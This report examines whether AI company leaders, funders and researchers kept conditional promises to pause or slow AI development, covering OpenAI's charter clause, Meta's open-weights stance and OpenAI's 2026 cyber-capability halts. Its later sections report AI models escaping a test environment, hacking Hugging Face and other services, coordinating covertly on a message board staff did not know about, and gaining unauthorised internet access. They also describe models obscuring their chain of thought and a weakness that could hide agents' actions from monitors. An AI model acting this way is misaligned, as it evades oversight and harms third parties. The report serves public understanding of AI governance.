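# Whether AI researchers, founders and funders kept their conditional promises to urge caution

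## What a conditional promise is and how to judge whether it was kept

A conditional promise about artificial intelligence is a recorded statement that a person will act with more caution, or urge others to, if a specified event happens. Heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made such promises, as have people who fund AI safety work and researchers inside and outside the companies. Some said they would stop training new models, while others said they would slow down, speak out or resign. The statements range from firm pledges in published company policies to hedged remarks on podcasts. By late 2026, many of the events they named as warning signs had happened, so it is possible to compare what people said with what they then did.

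A few terms come up throughout this report. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model tries things and whatever scores well is strengthened. It worries alignment researchers because a model can score well without behaving as intended. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Several labs made their most formal conditional promises in their safety frameworks.

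### The parts of a promise

Judging a conditional promise starts with the speaker's power to carry it out, because a promise the speaker can't keep means little. A chief executive can halt a training run, at least until the board or the investors object. A funder can stop paying, though money already invested is harder to recover. A researcher can do little more than resign or talk to the press.

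The trigger is the warning sign or event that the promise depends on. A useful trigger is one a stranger could check, such as a score on a published test. Most are much vaguer, such as systems becoming "dangerous" or progress becoming "too fast".

The promised act is most often a pause, meaning a halt to some or all training or release of more capable models. A promise to pause is vague unless it specifies what will stop and for how long. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible and whether it would help. A lab head who promises in passing to "pause" has therefore left much open to interpretation. It also matters whether the promise is unilateral (the speaker will stop whatever competitors do) or mutual (the speaker will stop only if the other leading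 developers verifiably do the same). A mutual promise in effect has a second trigger, which the speaker does not control.

A board, a regulator or an outside evaluator could decide whether the condition has been met, but usually whoever made the promise decides, and they are also the one who would lose by stopping.

The last consideration is what the speaker would lose by breaking the promise compared with keeping it. Breaking it mostly harms the speaker's reputation and only occasionally has legal or contractual consequences. A frontier lab that keeps its promise may lose revenue, staff and its place in the race. When keeping a promise would cost billions and breaking it would bring only some bad press, the promise alone is a poor guide to what the speaker will do.

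### Why promise to act later?

Somebody who is worried about AI could ask for an immediate halt, without tying it to a trigger. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, did this in March 2023. Its open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, so that governments could work out how to regulate. More than 30,000 people signed, according to EA Crux Project's *The AI Pause Debate*, but no leading lab paused. In May 2023, a shorter statement ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included several heads of leading labs who had not signed the first letter.

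Carl Shulman, a researcher whose scenarios for advanced AI have influenced the field, took the same position on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2024. He said he would support the second text but not the first, and gave what is still one of the fullest arguments for waiting.

Shulman argues that a pause is "much more impactful later on". He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI automates AI research, and he expects the gravest dangers, such as an AI takeover or the undermining of nuclear deterrence, to become real at around the same point. Having six months instead of two for a piece of alignment work could then decide whether it succeeds, while an extra six months in 2023 would have helped comparatively little. Political will should also be greater once the evidence is plain.

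Another part of the argument is that if only the worried companies or countries pause, the least worried ones gain ground. The 2023 letter covered the training of large models but left everyone free to keep building chip factories and data centres, so those who were behind could have used the time to catch up. A closer race leaves the leader less room to work on safety when it matters most. Shulman made an exception for a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. He also liked measures that keep a later pause possible, such as requiring developers to report large training runs to the government.

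80,000 Hours recorded Shulman saying it was possible that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would disproportionately give up the chance of later ones. People often retell this as the stronger claim that society will get only one attempt at a pause. That claim would make any early attempt reckless, while Shulman's describes a downside to weigh against the benefit.

Another reason to attach a condition is that researchers can study more powerful models before the halt begins. A rule such as "stop if tests show the system is dangerous" also attracts people who would reject a blanket ban, partly because nobody has to give up anything they are doing today. This helps build support, but it also means a lab can make the promise without any immediate sacrifice and learn only years later what it must give up to keep it.

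Holly Elmore, who directs the advocacy group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake to save calls for a pause until later. She argues that support for a pause grows as people get used to hearing about it, and that nobody can predict the last moment when a political demand would still work, so anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking now. Her position is closer to Shulman's than it sounds. PauseAI asks for an international pause, and Shulman has since explained that he objected to a unilateral one, because the 2023 letter was nominally global but in practice would have bound only the leading American lab. They still disagree about what would happen if the United States paused alone. Elmore expects foreign competitors to slow down too, since they would have no American frontier research to imitate, while Shulman expects them to close the gap.

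Some of this dispute comes from confusing asking for a pause with having one. Shulman mainly worries about pausing too early, while Elmore's point is about asking. The events of spring 2023 give her a little support, since the failure of the first letter did not stop lab heads from signing the second statement two months later. They don't test Shulman's claim, because nobody paused. One compromise between the two positions is to say publicly now what would justify a pause later. That is a conditional promise, and it only helps if the people who make it follow through.

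In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, raised a different objection, about honesty. They complained that people in AI safety kept telling them that stopping would be best but was infeasible, so one should argue for feasible measures and keep quiet about the rest. They called this lying because it predictably leaves the public with false beliefs. They wrote that it also harmed them in practice, because people they approached would reply that most safety experts did not want a stop. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, an early form of safety framework, which its supporters presented as a middle way between a moratorium and doing nothing.

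Commenters under the post raised objections that have some merit. One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Another asked whether the people who stayed silent really believed what Leahy and Alfour attributed to them, and worried that such a norm would lead people to accuse those who simply disagreed with them of secret dishonesty. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau later made the narrower request that lab employees who would prefer a ban on building artificial general intelligence to the current race should say so publicly.

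A person who makes a conditional promise, such as "I would back a pause if X happened", is being dishonest if they privately believe that X has already happened, but not if they sincerely think X is still to come. Outsiders seldom know what the speaker believed at the time, so they can seldom tell which is the case.

### The verdicts

Follow-through is what the speaker did after the trigger arrived, measured against what was promised. Six verdicts cover the cases:

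- Kept: the trigger came and the speaker did what they had said they would do.
- Partly kept: the trigger came and the speaker did some of it, or did it late, or for a shorter time than the words implied.
- Rewritten before the trigger: the speaker or the company changed or withdrew the promise before its condition came about.
- Trigger disputed: informed people looking at the same evidence disagree about whether the condition has come about.
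- Not kept: the trigger came, on the promise's own terms, and the speaker carried on as before.
- Cannot be judged: the wording is too loose, the record is too thin, or the trigger has not come.

We judge each promise by its original wording, so someone who said "I might" and then did not has broken no promise. A verdict of "not kept" does not mean the person was wrong to change course. People learn things, and some had decent reasons for dropping a promise, which deserve a full hearing. The verdicts cover only what people did, and Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about open models show how much is lost by leaving out their motives.

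### An example: Zuckerberg and open models

Meta began releasing its Llama models with open weights in 2023, so anyone could download the trained parameters and modify them. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. In April 2024 Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he strongly favoured openness but had not committed to releasing everything. He said that if there were "some qualitative change" in what a model could do, and Meta felt it was not responsible to open it, "then we won't".

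The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what sort of change Zuckerberg had in mind. Zuckerberg replied that this was hard to answer in the abstract, and that the real question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. He had the power to keep the promise, and the promised act was clear enough, but he named no specific trigger and Meta would judge whether it had come. Breaking the promise would have had very few consequences. This is a hedged intention, and Fortune (2025) fairly described it as leaving him "some wiggle room".

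In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that on an earnings call that day he acknowledged a possible shift but played it down. In April 2026 Meta released a model called Muse Spark without its weights. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, and noted that Meta hoped to open-source later versions.

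Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave Bloomberg a reason in June. TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports him as saying that the model "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly around biological risk. That is close to the 2024 condition. If Wang's account is right, the condition was met and Meta did what Zuckerberg had said it would do. The promise therefore counts as kept, though this judgment relies on Meta's own account of the trigger.

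Zuckerberg would have had a commercial reason to keep Muse Spark closed even if he had never said anything about safety, so his promise may not have affected the decision. In the same 2024 interview, he set a second, commercial condition. Patel asked whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion, supposing it were totally safe. Zuckerberg answered, "As long as it's helping us", and later added that the economics would get trickier if the model became more of the product itself. That had largely happened by 2026. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta had spent heavily on its new lab and was positioning the Muse models as the basis of an assistant across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses.

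Meta's next steps make the safety explanation harder to believe in full, though they don't refute it. In August 2026 the company released a family of small open models that run on a laptop and announced that it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In a long essay published with the release, Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the foundation of safety, according to PPC Land. Nolan suggested that Meta might also be trying to regain momentum against OpenAI and Anthropic and to reassure investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that critics of the move, including Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. In September Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for labs to hold models back but conceded that Meta did not open everything either, according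 to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

Then in October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, rated the strongest American open model by some distance. It was weaker than Muse Wonder, which Meta had introduced the same week and kept closed (Jiemian News, *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源*, 2026). A cautious company might open its second-best model and sell access to its best, but a company would also do this to win over developers without giving away its main product.

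An explanation based on safety has to account for what happened to the biological risk between April and October. Better safeguards may have reduced it. In June, Meta (2026) justified releasing a variant called Muse Spark Contemplating inside its own assistant partly by citing the model's strong record of refusing hazardous chemistry and biology requests. But refusals protect much less once the weights are released. Patel pointed out in 2024 that anybody could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and Zuckerberg agreed.

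So the conduct did match the words, but that is weak evidence that the words restrained anyone. Internal records would be stronger evidence if they showed that Meta had planned to open Muse Spark in April and changed the plan because of the biology results. Without such records, the informative cases are those in which caution conflicted with self-interest.

### Which promises leave a record

Unlike most of what people in the field have said about stopping, Zuckerberg's remark can at least be checked word for word. Leahy and Alfour wrote that many leaders of AI companies privately say that in a saner world, progress should stop, but will not say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race. They gave no names or quotations. Their claim may well be true, but it is hearsay and cannot support a verdict on any particular person.

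There are few public, written promises with a recognisable trigger, and they are not a fair sample. The people who talked most about danger made most of them, so they will also account for most of the broken ones. Ranking labs by the number of promises they broke would therefore favour labs that promised nothing. Broken promises are probably also noticed more than kept ones. A lab that drops a pledge makes news, but a researcher who quietly turns down a job because a condition they set privately has been met usually does not.

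Speakers also had audiences in mind. Saying that one would stop if things became dangerous can reassure regulators and help recruit worried researchers, whether or not the speaker expects to act on it. Remarks also become more definite when people repeat them, as Shulman's "it's possible" did when it became a single shot. The dated original therefore has to take precedence over later summaries, including those by people who feel betrayed.

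## The OpenAI charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI made its best-known conditional promise in its Charter, a single page of principles published in April 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

In the charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the specifics in case-by-case agreements, and it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as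 an example of a trigger. People in the field often call this the merge-and-assist clause, although it does not contain the word "merge".

Two labs that are both close to building AGI each have a reason to skip safety tests, because the other might finish first if they spend a month on them. If the lab that is behind has promised in advance to join the leader, the leader can take that month without fear of losing, but only if it believes the promise. The leader would also gain the other lab's staff and computing power.

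Keeping the promise would require OpenAI to stop competing and help a rival win. That is a much larger commitment than a pause, which lets a lab keep its models and customers. OpenAI did not ask any rival to promise the same, but it could not carry out the promise alone, because it would need the rival's agreement and the rival might not want the help.

The charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This is compatible with promising to help a rival that takes the lead, but a lab that spends years getting to the front gains investors and employees who want it to stay there.

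### Who stood behind it

Nobody signed the Charter, and OpenAI credited feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation, so the clause is the organisation's promise rather than any one person's. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the founders, were among OpenAI's leaders at the time, but there is little record of what they said about the clause in 2018.

Altman later vouched for the clause. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, he listed it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. He described it as a commitment to assist other organisations "instead of racing with them". OpenAI had given up nothing under the clause by then, and citing it helped persuade readers that the company could be trusted.

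Three months later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for an international agency that could inspect advanced AI systems. They also raised the idea of leading governments setting up a single project to take in much of the existing research, as 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) recalled. Such a project would also have ended the race, but under government control and without requiring OpenAI to step aside for a competitor.

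### Was a rival close?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which no standard test measures. To judge whether the promise applies, outsiders would have to agree on which work counts and how well a system must do it, then estimate a particular lab's chance of building such a system within two years. Most forecasts are about when anyone will build AGI, so they do not give the chance for a particular lab.

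The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. They could mean that the rival must be ahead of OpenAI, or only that it has a good chance of finishing first. This makes the clause hard to apply when no lab is clearly ahead. If three labs were level and each had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, all three would meet OpenAI's example of a trigger, and each could argue that the others should assist it.

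Several labs seem to have reached a similar level of autonomy at about the same time in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all broken into other companies' systems or their own makers', according to 新智元, though these incidents are poor evidence about most economically valuable work. In April, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, on par with OpenAI's. By October, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, 新智元 reported. Valuations reflect expected profits, so they are weak evidence of how close a company is to AGI, but these show that investors had stopped treating Anthropic as a distant follower.

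The heads of both companies also talked as if very powerful AI was near. In September Altman told Fortune that he did not think the labs could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and monitoring (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry. In October Altman told staff that OpenAI had to decide within a year which plan for governing advanced AI to push for (龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*). These remarks are not estimates of a particular lab's odds, but someone who took them at face value could reasonably have put Anthropic's chance of reaching AGI within two years above one half. Showing that Anthropic was clearly ahead of OpenAI would have been much harder.

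OpenAI has since backed a measure that might help. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs track progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had already published the company's own figures. If rivals published comparable scores, outsiders would have a better idea of which lab was ahead, though they would still have to argue about how far that lab was from AGI.

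### Would any rival have counted as value-aligned?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the rival OpenAI promised to assist. Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, left in 2020 with a group of colleagues after long disagreements over how to build and govern AI safely. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Anthropic also sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt a lab's training runs when AI might cause mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in losses, as 龙 reported. It is hard to deny that Anthropic is safety-conscious, at least by the industry's standards.

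Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Oreskovic.

"Value-aligned" is easier to dispute, because OpenAI did not write down whose values it meant. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and a lab that receives its main competitor's staff and computers has concentrated a good deal of power. Altman has since put more weight on this worry. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman (2026) called a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way "much better" than one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence. Someone who believes this has a principled reason to refuse to help any front-runner, however careful it is.

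Herbst (2026) offers a less flattering explanation in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, arguing that the heads of the labs race because they distrust each other, and that each believes he is the one who can be trusted to build AI safely. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, traces much of the race to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, the clause was flawed from the start, because the rival most likely to qualify was founded by people who had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, and OpenAI's leaders were poorly placed to judge it fairly.

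### Who had the right to decide?

OpenAI did not specify in the Charter who would decide when the promise applies. The decision would presumably fall to its board, which in 2018 governed a non-profit. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026. One of the two who do not, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. The other nine would have to decide whether the company should stop competing while also being responsible for its value.

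OpenAI accepted a more checkable condition in its partnership with Microsoft, where money depended on it. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison describes a 2023 agreement, later reported by The Information, that tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This was a strange definition of intelligence, but an accountant could have applied it. Willison also describes an October 2025 agreement that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and concludes that the companies dropped the arrangement altogether in April 2026. OpenAI never set a measurable threshold or arranged independent verification for its promise to assist a rival.

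### What OpenAI did

OpenAI is known to have come closest to joining a rival in November 2023, in the days after its board dismissed Altman. The directors asked Amodei to become chief executive and raised the possibility of merging with Anthropic. He declined both, according to a Reuters report from the time that 新智元 recounts. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever, then on the board, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about merging. Sutskever said that the other directors liked the idea more than he did, and that it failed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

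This episode's resemblance to the clause is probably superficial. The board needed a new leader, and nobody involved is known to have cited the Charter or argued that Anthropic was close to AGI. The episode does show that OpenAI's directors once considered joining a competitor, and that the competitor could refuse.

No known record shows OpenAI formally considering the clause at any other time. In April 2026 the company left it out of its newest statement of principles. Altman wrote only that OpenAI would at times have to work with other AGI developers, governments and international bodies to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not say that OpenAI would stop competing with another developer or assist it. In the same document he promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the clause or explain its omission.

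Desmarais understandably took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but OpenAI did not formally withdraw the promise. The Charter, with the promise still in it, was on OpenAI's website alongside the five new principles in late June, three weeks after OpenAI (2026) had described those principles as the ones that guide its work.

Altman's later remarks suggest cooperation between competing labs rather than the clause's promise to stop competing. When Fortune's editor asked him in September why he did not get into a room with Amodei and the other lab heads to agree on a safety plan, he replied, "I think that will happen", and added that egos and profit must not get in the way. Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google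 Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). This was a form of assistance, but the three companies were still competing.

In October Altman described three possible endgames for AI to staff, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported. He reportedly preferred the first, an international inspectorate. The second was a merger of the leading labs, or at least of their research, into a single body. In the third, which he called terrible, one company would use its lead to deprive everyone else of computing power. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, which would make it hard for the company to stop competing, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

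By the end of November, two of the three founders were publicly defending competition. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They proposed limits on capability that would bind every lab, so that cautious ones would not fall behind. OpenAI had moved from a unilateral promise to step aside towards a mutual promise to slow down. Constantin noted that the post did not say who would check compliance.

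### The case for OpenAI and the case against

OpenAI's best defence is that the condition was never met, because no rival had a clear lead. OpenAI had also hedged from the beginning, presenting its example as what a typical trigger "might be". If it had joined Anthropic anyway, the race that the clause was supposed to end would have continued among Google, Meta and others. The law has become an obstacle as well. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging an agreement to slow AI down, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. An agreement by one of the largest AI companies to stop competing with another would invite a stronger complaint.

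Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to how OpenAI wrote the clause. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was close, careful enough and had the right values, and it could keep competing if it answered "no" to any of these. It would also be judging the competitor it had most reason to resent. It is hard to think of any event that would have forced OpenAI to admit that the condition had been met. Meanwhile, the company benefited from the promise, as Altman's 2023 essay shows. The timing of the new principles also looks bad, because they appeared in the month Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in value. That may be a coincidence, but Altman had promised to explain such changes and did not explain this one.

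The defence succeeds against the charge that OpenAI broke its word, because on the stricter reading of "before we do" the trigger had not occurred by late 2026. On the looser reading it may well have occurred, and it is unclear from the Charter which reading is right. The verdict is therefore "cannot be judged". If OpenAI confirms that the 2026 principles replaced the Charter, "rewritten before the trigger" would be a better verdict, at least for those who accept the stricter reading.

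## Sam Altman's promise to slow down if capability outran safety

OpenAI has never stepped aside for a rival under its charter, but on 18 August 2026 it announced that it had stopped part of its model training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Altman wrote on X that the company had "always said we would take action" if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI can keep this promise on its own. Altman had not always stated it so plainly, though, and the firmest version comes from a company policy.

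### Altman's statements from 2023 to 2025

In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. He added that if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The first remark is about labs slowing down together, and the second is about releasing models, not training them. Neither includes a condition that an outsider could check, though Altman did call for public standards on when a developer "should stop a training run".

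Three months later, Altman asked the government to set standards of this kind. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability, and proposed an agency that could revoke licences. OpenAI would then no longer have been the only judge of whether it could safely continue. He did not back the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in March, but he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

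By May 2025 Altman's position had changed considerably. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to require government approval in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a "light touch" federal framework instead. He gave serious reasons: America's lead over China was not large, and complying with different rules in every state would slow American companies down. He did not say that OpenAI would relax its own safety rules, but without a licensing agency, those rules were most of what remained of his promise.

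### The rule for Critical capability

OpenAI had published a new version of those rules three weeks before the hearing. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

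A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that point "until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" good enough for Critical capability.

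This is much easier to check than anything Altman had said himself, but the word "specified" weakens it. Read alone, that wording would let OpenAI resume as soon as somebody had written a standard down. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, so the sensible reading is that the company must stop, write the standard and meet it before resuming.

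OpenAI would also judge its own compliance. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that overall risk did not rise meaningfully and remain more careful than the competitor. It is not known to have used this clause in 2026.

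*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, said the Critical level for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high". Within a year and a half, OpenAI had a model that reached that level.

### From Hugging Face to Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Forlini also wrote that agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff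 did not know about.

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run them, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

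On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown.

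OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not given the exact days, but much of the pause may have been over by 7 August. The Astra finding led to a more selective halt, in which each piece of work could resume once it met the new standard. Retellings often merge the two events, which makes the two-week pause look like OpenAI applying its Critical rule.

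On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra as the first model it had rated Critical. Outside the automated tests, experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

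The delay seems to have led to some real improvement. OpenAI built a test, based on the July incident, that gave models a very hard task and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cybersecurity work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a model that does well on a test based on one past incident may still fail in a new way.

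### What stopped and what it cost

| What OpenAI stopped | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | Restricted use resumed fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the July incident | Two weeks later |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | Probably 28 August |
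| Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | 7 August | Resumed gradually |
| Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

Throughout August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, product work, and any Astra work that already met the new standard. It announced no halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It is therefore too broad to say that "OpenAI paused training" that month.

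The most important item was the hold on a large reinforcement learning (RL) run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company's "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that on 28 August it had restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused". The word "planned" suggests that the run had not begun, which seems inconsistent with restarting it. The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same run, since OpenAI mentioned no other of that size, but the company never explicitly confirmed this. If so, the hold lasted at least ten days and perhaps several weeks.

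OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total. For monitoring, automated detectors now check the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the models' actions and written reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

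All this uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the proportion varies widely by type of work. People sometimes mistake this for a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power. It is still a considerable amount, which OpenAI could have used for customers or research. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the hack investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to its largest run probably mattered more.

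### Pachocki's warning and the second halt

On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist also made a conditional promise, writing in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

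Pachocki's account of monitoring gives reason to worry about relying on the August safeguards. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Pachocki reported that the company's ability to do so was "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any down. He thought researchers might overcome these problems, but he expected limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back progress.

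Pachocki did not want to stop altogether. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AIs, and he believed automating AI research was the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. But he warned against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness". He wanted commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become binding standards enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

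That was closer to Altman's 2023 position than his 2025 one, and OpenAI's political work did not obviously match it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

Pachocki's promise was first tested two weeks later, on 20 September, when an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early Reuters story carried by KSL, dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake.) OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them internally, and resumed on 1 October. This halt was shorter than the first but broader.

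During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own containment, fixed the flaws they found and barred frontier training from the internet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August it had focused on isolating its higher-risk and untrusted work. The second incident came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, believing its new security requirements were adequate, so the company had probably resumed too early. It deserves credit for stopping again when it found this out.

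Outsiders could confirm only part of the repair. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

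### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

For 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September, OpenAI suspected but had not confirmed that Astra was Critical. Some work on the model continued during that time, so OpenAI did not "halt further development" in the ordinary sense.

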